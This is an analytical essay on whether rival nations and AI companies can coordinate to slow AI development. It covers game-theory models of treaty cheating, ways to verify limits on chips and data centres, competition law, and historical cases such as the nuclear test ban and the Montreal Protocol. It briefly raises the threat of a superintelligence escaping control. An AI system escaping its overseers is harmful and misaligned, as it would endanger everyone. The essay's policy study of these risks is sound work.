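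Amodei proposes pacing AI development while keeping the American lead. A great advantage of this plan is that the United States could begin without China's consent. But the slowdown could last only as long as the lead allowed. To slow down for longer, the United States would have to extend its lead, probably by further restricting China's access to chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably see that as an attempt to win the race rather than to make it safer. People who worry mainly about Chinese domination would find this plan the most attractive, while people who worry mainly about loss of control might find the slowdown too short.

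A joint project deals with the fear of coming second by having rivals work together. It would also let safety research continue and let countries decide together when to take the next step. But Carlsmith thinks an international body could hardly judge whether a new model was safe without sharing algorithms and other secrets among its members. The United States has the most secrets to lose, though it would lose less by sharing them if its security is so poor that China can steal them anyway.

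The joint project would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, which is one of the two outcomes Harris wants to avoid. Harris calls the other "Let It Rip", in which everyone gets powerful AI with few restrictions. The narrow path between them is more a standard for judging treaties than a rival treaty. A ban or a pause could fail that standard too, if enforcing it gave a few governments sweeping surveillance powers. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint in general could concentrate power, and fears that a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

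Some of these proposals can be combined. The United States could slow its own companies while negotiating a treaty, and a country could make developers liable for harm whichever international plan it preferred. But liability would burden some developers more than others. Harris wants it to make open-source AI more responsible, and a company that lets anyone download a model has little control over how people use it. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China might see strict liability as one more American trade barrier.

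Harris wants people to start coordinating before they know what the alternative is. One way would be a short standstill, in which neither country trained a more capable model while they negotiated. It would make the talks much safer. But both countries would also have less to lose by delaying, so they might take longer to agree, and the one more comfortable with the standstill could hold out for better terms.

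## Cheating, verification and enforcement

A government that has agreed to stop racing still has to worry that its rival is racing in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner objects to arms control for superintelligence because of this danger, known as breakout. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a country that breaks a treaty with a secret crash programme and gains a huge lead before anyone can respond.

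Aschenbrenner compares a pause in AI with nuclear arms control. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build some could threaten all the others. Aschenbrenner thinks a pause in AI would be like a world with no nuclear weapons if a lead of a few months were decisive. Governments worried enough to sign a treaty would also understand how much a country could gain by cheating. Aschenbrenner would prefer the United States and its allies to build up a lead of about two years, then offer China a deal once China knows it can't win.

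Many opponents of a pause never raise the objection that countries could cheat in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of a debater who keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone, which almost nobody proposes. The supporter in the same imaginary debate accepts that secret cheating is a reasonable worry and suggests that each country monitor the other's data centres.

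The objection depends on a small lead being decisive, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. It also depends on a cheater staying hidden long enough to gain that lead, and most work since 2024 has been about how to prevent this.

### Confidence, penalties and repeated play

Inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement if the AI race is an assurance game, in which each government prefers to stop as long as it is confident that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by continuing even when it knows its rival has stopped, so an agreement also needs penalties for cheating. Whether a government would cheat depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is, and its rival can't be sure of that, so negotiators have to plan for a prisoner's dilemma.

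When the same players meet repeatedly, the penalty for cheating can be the loss of future cooperation. Suppose two countries choose every year whether to race, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Let *T* be the payoff from cheating, *R* from mutual restraint and *P* from a mutual race. Let *δ* be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. *δ* is below 1 if the country is impatient or thinks there may not be a next year.

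A country that keeps the agreement gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A country that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For example, in the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the payoffs at a 5% risk are 0.5 for cheating, 0 for mutual restraint and −0.45 for a mutual race. The threshold for *δ* is therefore 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. A country with a *δ* of 0.8 gains 0.5 by cheating but later loses 1.8, so it keeps the agreement. A country with a *δ* of 0.4 later loses only 0.3, so it cheats.

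This reasoning fails if one successful cheat ends the game, which Abraham and colleagues expect to happen with AGI. A country that secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it gets its 0.5 and never faces the years of −0.45. Cheating is then the better choice no matter how much the country cares about the future.

The rival therefore has to respond before the secret programme succeeds. Let *q* be the probability that the rival finds the programme in time and starts racing again. Cheating is now worth *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T* on average, and it stops being worthwhile when *q* reaches (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). This is the same formula as before, but the 0.53 is now a probability of getting caught. Inspectors who would catch a cheat slightly more than half the time could deter this country, even though the prisoner's dilemma is played only once.

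### Detection time and breakout time

Detection and response are useful only if together they take less time than a cheater needs to succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the time a cheater needs changes during a pause. In its model, one country is six months behind the other when both stop. If the follower then cheats, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it had been making most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas and has fewer left to learn as it gets closer.

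The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that breaks it can advance, because Gan assumes that both countries keep acquiring chips and double their computing power every six months. The table compares the follower's catch-up time with the time the leader needs to react, assuming that monitoring takes six months to discover a secret programme and the leader takes another two months to respond.

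| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up | Time to spare after detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 4.0 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 0.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | None: the response comes 2.3 months late |

An agreement that also limited the production of new chips would slow this process. A follower that already had as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the beginning.

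With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and its rival might find that risk hard to accept. Reducing it to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and the countries in Gan's model would not agree to pay for even twice as much. They would cooperate voluntarily for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts.

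Gan also assumes that a follower wins by overtaking a leader that has paused development. In the same simulation, the leader resumes after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that level brings decisive power, the follower's cheating fails even if nobody notices it. Aschenbrenner's objection is stronger when the leader cheats, because the leader doesn't need to catch up. Gan doesn't calculate how quickly a leader could break out, and assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond.

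Another way to gain time is to stop further from the danger. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a pause at a level from which a skilled team would need two or three years to build dangerous AI. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The post estimates that AI is already only one or two years from full recursive self-improvement, so the pause would mean destroying some of the best existing models, including GPT-6. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so destroying the leading models would gain only that much time.

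### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control, because so few companies can make them. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

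Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its search for large data centres located only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. It also uses a lot of electricity at a very steady rate, though so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

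How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Some other proposals set the training limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.

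The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip ran at half its top speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 63 years | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Satellites usually find it unless someone hides it |
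| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

The lower limit is therefore much easier to break unnoticed, but a small violation would also do less harm. A country trying to overtake the frontier in secret would need a far larger site, which would be easier to discover.

Inside a known data centre, the problem is to find out what the chips are doing. The operator could declare every job, and inspectors could repeat a sample of them to see whether the results matched. They would then check that the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of the chips' working time, leaving too little for a secret training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

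- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying.

Whistleblowers and interviews need little preparation, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about the cheating. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers develop them much further. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres, but it is still a design.

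*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Auditors who worked full-time inside a company, like the embedded evaluators promised in 2026, would leave fewer gaps in monitoring. They would still find it easier to check how much computing power went into a model than what the model can do. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

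### What inspectors could miss

Carlsmith warns that research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and nobody knows how to find every cluster that small.

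Such discoveries would let a cheat finish training much sooner. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need six years for a training run of 10²⁷ calculations. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the same site could train an equally capable model in about eight months. Cheats could also spread a run across several smaller sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

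Scher thinks governments could still make secret research difficult. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas work at scale. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. Scher also suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, and paying rewards like those of an American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

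This plan depends on research needing people. If AI systems come to do most of the research, anyone who cheats will need fewer human accomplices, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

### What inspections give away

Inspections that reassure a rival can also give it useful information. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley points out that records of chip use could reveal how a company trains its models, which data centres do military work and how fast a country could expand its computing power. A rival might use better AI to extract more from the same records years later.

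Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about spying hands over less information, leaving its rival with more doubts. Opponents of the agreement then use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which make the first government more worried about spying. Cankaya's design tries to avoid this by letting each side repeat declared jobs on computers it trusts and by controlling which results they share. Whatever the design, how much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was in 1963, when Moscow offered three nuclear inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

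A country that expects its lead to be decisive may not want monitoring, which would warn its rival in time to respond. American officials might see inspections this way as their lead grows. Chinese officials might welcome the warning but fear that inspectors would help the United States find bombing targets.

### Responding to a violation

Detecting cheating achieves little unless someone can act on it. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it, they have provided "information, not a warning." Sanctions can hurt the country responsible, but they can't remove the copies.

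The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relies on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the forbidden project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another in a similar way without a treaty, by sabotaging any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies the main weakness in this idea, which is that a state has to see the attempt in time. A state that misjudges what it sees might attack a harmless data centre and start a war.

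In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. This threat is credible because the victim gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait. But if joining the race would add enough to the danger, a government does better to stay out even while its rival races. It then can't credibly threaten to resume, and a rival that sees less danger could exploit this. The worried government would need a penalty that didn't require it to build dangerous AI itself, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

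### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle that governments don't. The Sherman Act in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and lists those that limit production or technical development as examples. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to release better models for six months, they might break both laws.

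Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines the problem under US antitrust law. A regulator could see a joint pause as a restriction on output, and an agreement about who develops which kind of model as a way of dividing up the market. Companies might also break the law by sharing commercially sensitive information, which makes it risky for them to check one another's compliance.

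Good intentions are not a reliable defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which was bad for the public, a pause might be good for it, but the case confirmed that agreeing to hold back a technology can be illegal.

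A 2023 EU regulation already exempts many joint research projects from competition law, on the grounds that they can speed up progress and benefit consumers. It could cover joint work on safety, but it is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research. American regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. The same year, Anthropic asked for guidance on what AI companies could do together for safety. Felstead thinks that uncertainty can deter companies even from legal cooperation, and proposes new guidance and legal safe harbours modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

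A safe harbour for safety tests would be fairly easy to justify, but the leading companies might abuse one for pauses to save money on research or keep out newcomers. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring a regulator to approve each pause and set an end date.

Companies can avoid most of these problems by asking for a law that slows all of them. American law generally protects joint lobbying, and a company that obeys a binding rule has not conspired with its competitors. The rule would also apply to companies that refused to join a voluntary pause.

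## What earlier cases of restraint show

Governments have had to deal with secret cheating, intrusive inspections and reluctant companies before. Harris draws hope from the nuclear test ban, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and limits on editing human embryos. A fair test of the historical record also has to include failures, such as the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 and the ban on biological weapons that the Soviet Union secretly broke. Five questions make it easier to compare such cases with the AI race:

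- Was the danger common knowledge?
- Did people have an alternative to what they gave up?
- Could others see whether they complied?
- How much private gain did they give up?
- Did anyone cheat?

### The nuclear test ban

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout from the test showered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of fallout grew into a worldwide protest movement, although the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. A study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

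The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first responded by pausing their tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause held for nearly three years without an agreed system of inspections. France had not joined, and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and conducted 59 tests by the end of that year, so it had probably been preparing for some time. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any year before the pause.

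Talks on a nuclear test ban kept stalling over underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Negotiators finished it in under two weeks because it needed no inspectors, although Harris says that people worked hard to build infrastructure for monitoring and enforcing the test ban.

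The Limited Test Ban Treaty also required little sacrifice. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that President Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 568 US and Soviet tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards. Kimball and Boese think the treaty may even have delayed further arms control, because the public lost interest once the explosions were out of sight.

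France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Among the parties, compliance was good but perhaps not perfect. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air. Israel and South Africa had both joined the treaty, but independent experts have strong evidence that a flash in 1979 was an Israeli atmospheric test, probably with South African help.

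A 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests is better evidence for Harris. It has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. Yet countries have carried out fewer than twelve tests in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a test since 1945. The largest nuclear powers had learned a great deal from earlier tests, so stopping was easier for them than it would have been in 1963.

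This restraint is now under strain. The treaty's monitoring network can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that in February an American official accused China of a smaller secret test in 2020 and said the United States was ready to respond in kind. China called the accusation a lie, and outside analysts found no conclusive evidence either way. A violation too small to detect may have little military use, but suspicion of one can still give a rival a reason to abandon restraint.

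### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before anyone had firmly established the cause of the hole, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely.

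CFCs were fairly easy to give up. They brought in only about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest manufacturer, and DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes too. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. This supports Harris's claim that people can start coordinating before they know what the alternative is, since the prospect of an agreement gave companies a reason to develop substitutes.

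The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. A country that hoped to profit by ignoring the treaty would have found fewer and fewer customers and had trouble buying CFCs for its own use. Every country eventually joined.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion over many decades and, even if it acted alone, bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Restraint was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

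Some people did cheat. Smugglers sold CFCs on the black market in the 1990s. In 2018, scientists sampling the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. A few years of cheating slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery but gave nobody power over anyone else.

### Editing human embryos

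Scientists and governments have tried to prevent anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited human embryo, because an error could harm the child and pass to later generations. But laboratories in both the US and China have continued to edit embryos for research. Harris therefore overstates what happened when he says that once the risks became clear, "even the US and China coordinated to prevent that kind of research".

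In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that starting pregnancies with edited embryos would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Congress barred American regulators from considering applications for trials with such embryos, and China already had guidelines against them. Grace (2022) finds it notable in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries arrived at similar limits without a treaty, even though editing embryos might make a country more competitive.

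In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had recruited couples using a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans, but the public learned of them only when a journalist found his documents in a clinical trials registry. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

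The restraint survived because almost everyone condemned He and because few people stood to gain by copying him. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually avoid doing so by having a clinic screen their embryos. The temptation to edit embryos would be much greater if editing could reliably make children healthier or more intelligent. Investors already see some promise in it, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe.

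### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would control atomic energy everywhere, starting with the uranium mines, and its inspectors could enter any country. No government could use a veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

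Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and work out inspections afterwards. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building them. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific.

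The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, so it was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that left the Soviet Union without the bomb.

This is the most troubling case for Harris's fourth premise. Everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, everyone knew that everyone else knew, and governments tried to coordinate on an alternative. They failed because the United States wouldn't give up its lead without inspections, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections while it was behind. The United States and China could have the same argument about AI.

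### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and expected to gain little from biological ones. An international convention in 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox while claiming to do civilian research. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

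Western governments had suspicions, but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, formerly second in command at Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections could have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

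The United States did not restart its own programme, and the convention survived. That was possible because biological weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive, a defector's warning after more than fifteen years would come far too late.

### The vaccine trials that companies didn't run

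Companies sometimes hold back too. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptation, in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. One concerns the 2020 race for a Covid vaccine.

Researchers normally give thousands of volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers instead, which can be much faster. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought vaccines into use one to eight months sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the delay cost at least $1 trillion and led to at least 100,000 deaths.

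No company ran a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, before regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines. The British government committed about $44 million to one in October 2020 (Kahn, 2020, *U.K. drug trial will deliberately expose young people to coronavirus*), but researchers didn't infect the first volunteers until 2021. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this restraint to medical ethics and to the boards that review experiments. The public will blame a board if a volunteer dies but won't give it much credit if a vaccine arrives early. A company that broke the rules to infect volunteers might have gone out of business.

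So companies that were racing one another did not take a valuable shortcut, which is encouraging. But most of the trillion dollars would have gone to the public. Pfizer and Moderna could sell all the vaccine they made either way, so two extra months may not have been worth much to them. According to AI Impacts, this uncertainty about who would have gained is the best reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

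Restraint on challenge trials also applied to a method rather than a goal, since companies could still try to be first with a vaccine by running ordinary trials as fast as possible. The equivalent in AI would be a rule against one dangerous training method, which companies might accept much more readily than a limit on their models' capabilities.

### AI on the same five questions

| Case | Was the danger common knowledge? | Was there an alternative? | Could others see violations? | How much private gain was at stake? | Did anyone cheat? |
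|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban of 1963 | Yes | Underground tests | Yes, from a distance | Little | Possibly, in 1979 |
| Montreal Protocol | Largely | Substitute chemicals | Yes, by sampling the air | Little | Smugglers and some factories |
| Limits on embryo editing | Among scientists | Embryo screening | Poorly | Little so far | He Jiankui |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | None acceptable to both sides | Only with intrusive inspections | Enormous | It never took effect |
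| Biological weapons ban | Yes | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | Little for the US, more in Soviet eyes | The Soviet Union, for about 20 years |
| Covid challenge trials | Among doctors and regulators | Ordinary trials | Yes, regulators saw the trial data | Uncertain | No known case |
| AI race | Partly | Less powerful AI, for many purposes | Large data centres yes, research hardly | Enormous | There is no binding agreement to break |

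Common knowledge of the danger explains little about why some attempts at restraint succeeded and others failed. It was at least as strong in 1946, when governments failed to agree, as in 1987, when they succeeded. Having an alternative seems to matter more, because where restraint lasted, people could usually still get most of what they wanted, whether that was new warheads, refrigeration or healthy children. The record therefore favours the version of the fourth premise that Harris gave on stage, which also requires people to see that there is another path. Six cases are too few to prove this, and they are not a random sample.

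AI systems well short of superintelligence are a partial substitute for it. Hospitals and laboratories could keep benefiting from them, and companies could keep selling them. But no substitute would give governments what they hope to gain by being first, such as military superiority. In that respect, the AI race is more like the competition for atomic bombs than the market for CFCs.

Limits on AI development would be easier to verify than the biological weapons ban, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter for growing anthrax. They would be harder to verify than the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because satellites and air samplers can't detect improvements in algorithms.

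Companies can also profit from AI more easily than in most of these cases. Some of the benefit of nuclear power goes to people who breathe cleaner air, and the builder waits years for the rest. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later. That makes it harder to win support for strict regulation.

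Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists set safety rules for genetic engineering after pausing some of their experiments, and Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The contrast is fair for voluntary restraint, but chemical companies stopped making CFCs once a law bound their competitors too.

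AI also differs from most of the earlier cases in a way the five questions don't cover. AI Impacts points out that the harm from older technologies mostly grew with the amount people used, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as worrying as one. He Jiankui's experiment harmed few people, and the factories in China did limited damage. A single superintelligence that escaped could endanger everyone, so an agreement that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol might still not be enough. But the same danger gives each government its own reason to hold back. Fallout from American nuclear tests poisoned Americans, which gave their government a similar reason on a much smaller scale.

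### How common restraint is

Grace argues that people pursue very few of the technologies they could, and that economic forces are weaker than most people suppose. This challenges the view, common among people who think the AI race is unstoppable, that somebody will build any technology that offers a large advantage. In one of Grace's examples, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace's other examples include human cloning, fracking and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming.

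Matthijs Maas adds many military cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage.

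Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been because they forget examples of it. They remember weapons that were built, such as the hydrogen bomb, better than weapons that never were. When historians do notice an unbuilt weapon, they may assume that it would never have worked, even if officials at the time gave it up because of the risks.

The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned technology as an example of restraint. Maas cites electric cars, which did well in the United States around 1900 and then declined. Poor batteries seem a more likely cause than the one Maas gives, which is that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. A bomb that could destroy a continent would have been almost useless because it would also have endangered whoever used it. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

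These two errors can be large. Suppose rivals have considered 100 dangerous technologies, raced to build 50 and held back from the other 50. If people remember 90% of the races but only 10% of the cases of restraint, they will recall 45 races and 5 cases of restraint, and will conclude that rivals hold back only 10% of the time. But if 40 of the 50 abandoned technologies were worth very little, then rivals held back from only 10 of the 60 tempting ones, or about 17%. In this example, the true rate of restraint is higher than the 10% people remember but far below the 50% that a simple count gives.

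Undiscovered cheating makes the record look better than it is. Until defectors revealed its secret program, a historian could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. Restraint can also look solid because countries don't yet have a strong enough reason to abandon it. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could eventually be worth more than $1 trillion a year, but the worst harm from global warming is still to come, and a country suffering from severe heat might be less willing to hold off.

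By October 2023, AI Impacts had investigated only three of the cases on its list in detail: geoengineering, challenge trials and nuclear power. Nuclear power is a good example of restraint that lasted without an agreement. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to do the same after the Fukushima accident, while France kept getting about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors led to more than $3 billion in costs and 1,100 deaths a year, counting climate damage. Germany could keep to its decision because French reactors did not threaten it.

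History is strong evidence against the claim that people always build what they can. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold back from superintelligence, because no earlier case of lasting restraint involved both such large private gains and compliance that was so hard to check. Nuclear weapons probably come closest in the size of the gain. Most governments that considered building them decided not to, and Kennedy's fear that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s proved wrong. But nine countries have them today, and nine builders of superintelligence would be far too many if losing control of one would be a catastrophe.

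## What happened in 2026 when rival companies said the pace was too fast

In September 2026 the heads of competing AI companies said publicly, within days of one another, that AI was advancing too fast. This was a rough test of Harris's fourth premise, that people can coordinate on an alternative if they all know the race is unacceptable and know that the others know it. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training and given outside evaluators more access. But the companies had not agreed on a common limit, and they kept releasing new models.

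### The warnings

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could learn to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

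Many senior people signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason similar to Harris's argument.

But the employees asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown, so someone happy with the current pace could also sign. The statement showed publicly that people at rival companies shared a fear, but not how much danger would make any of them hold back.

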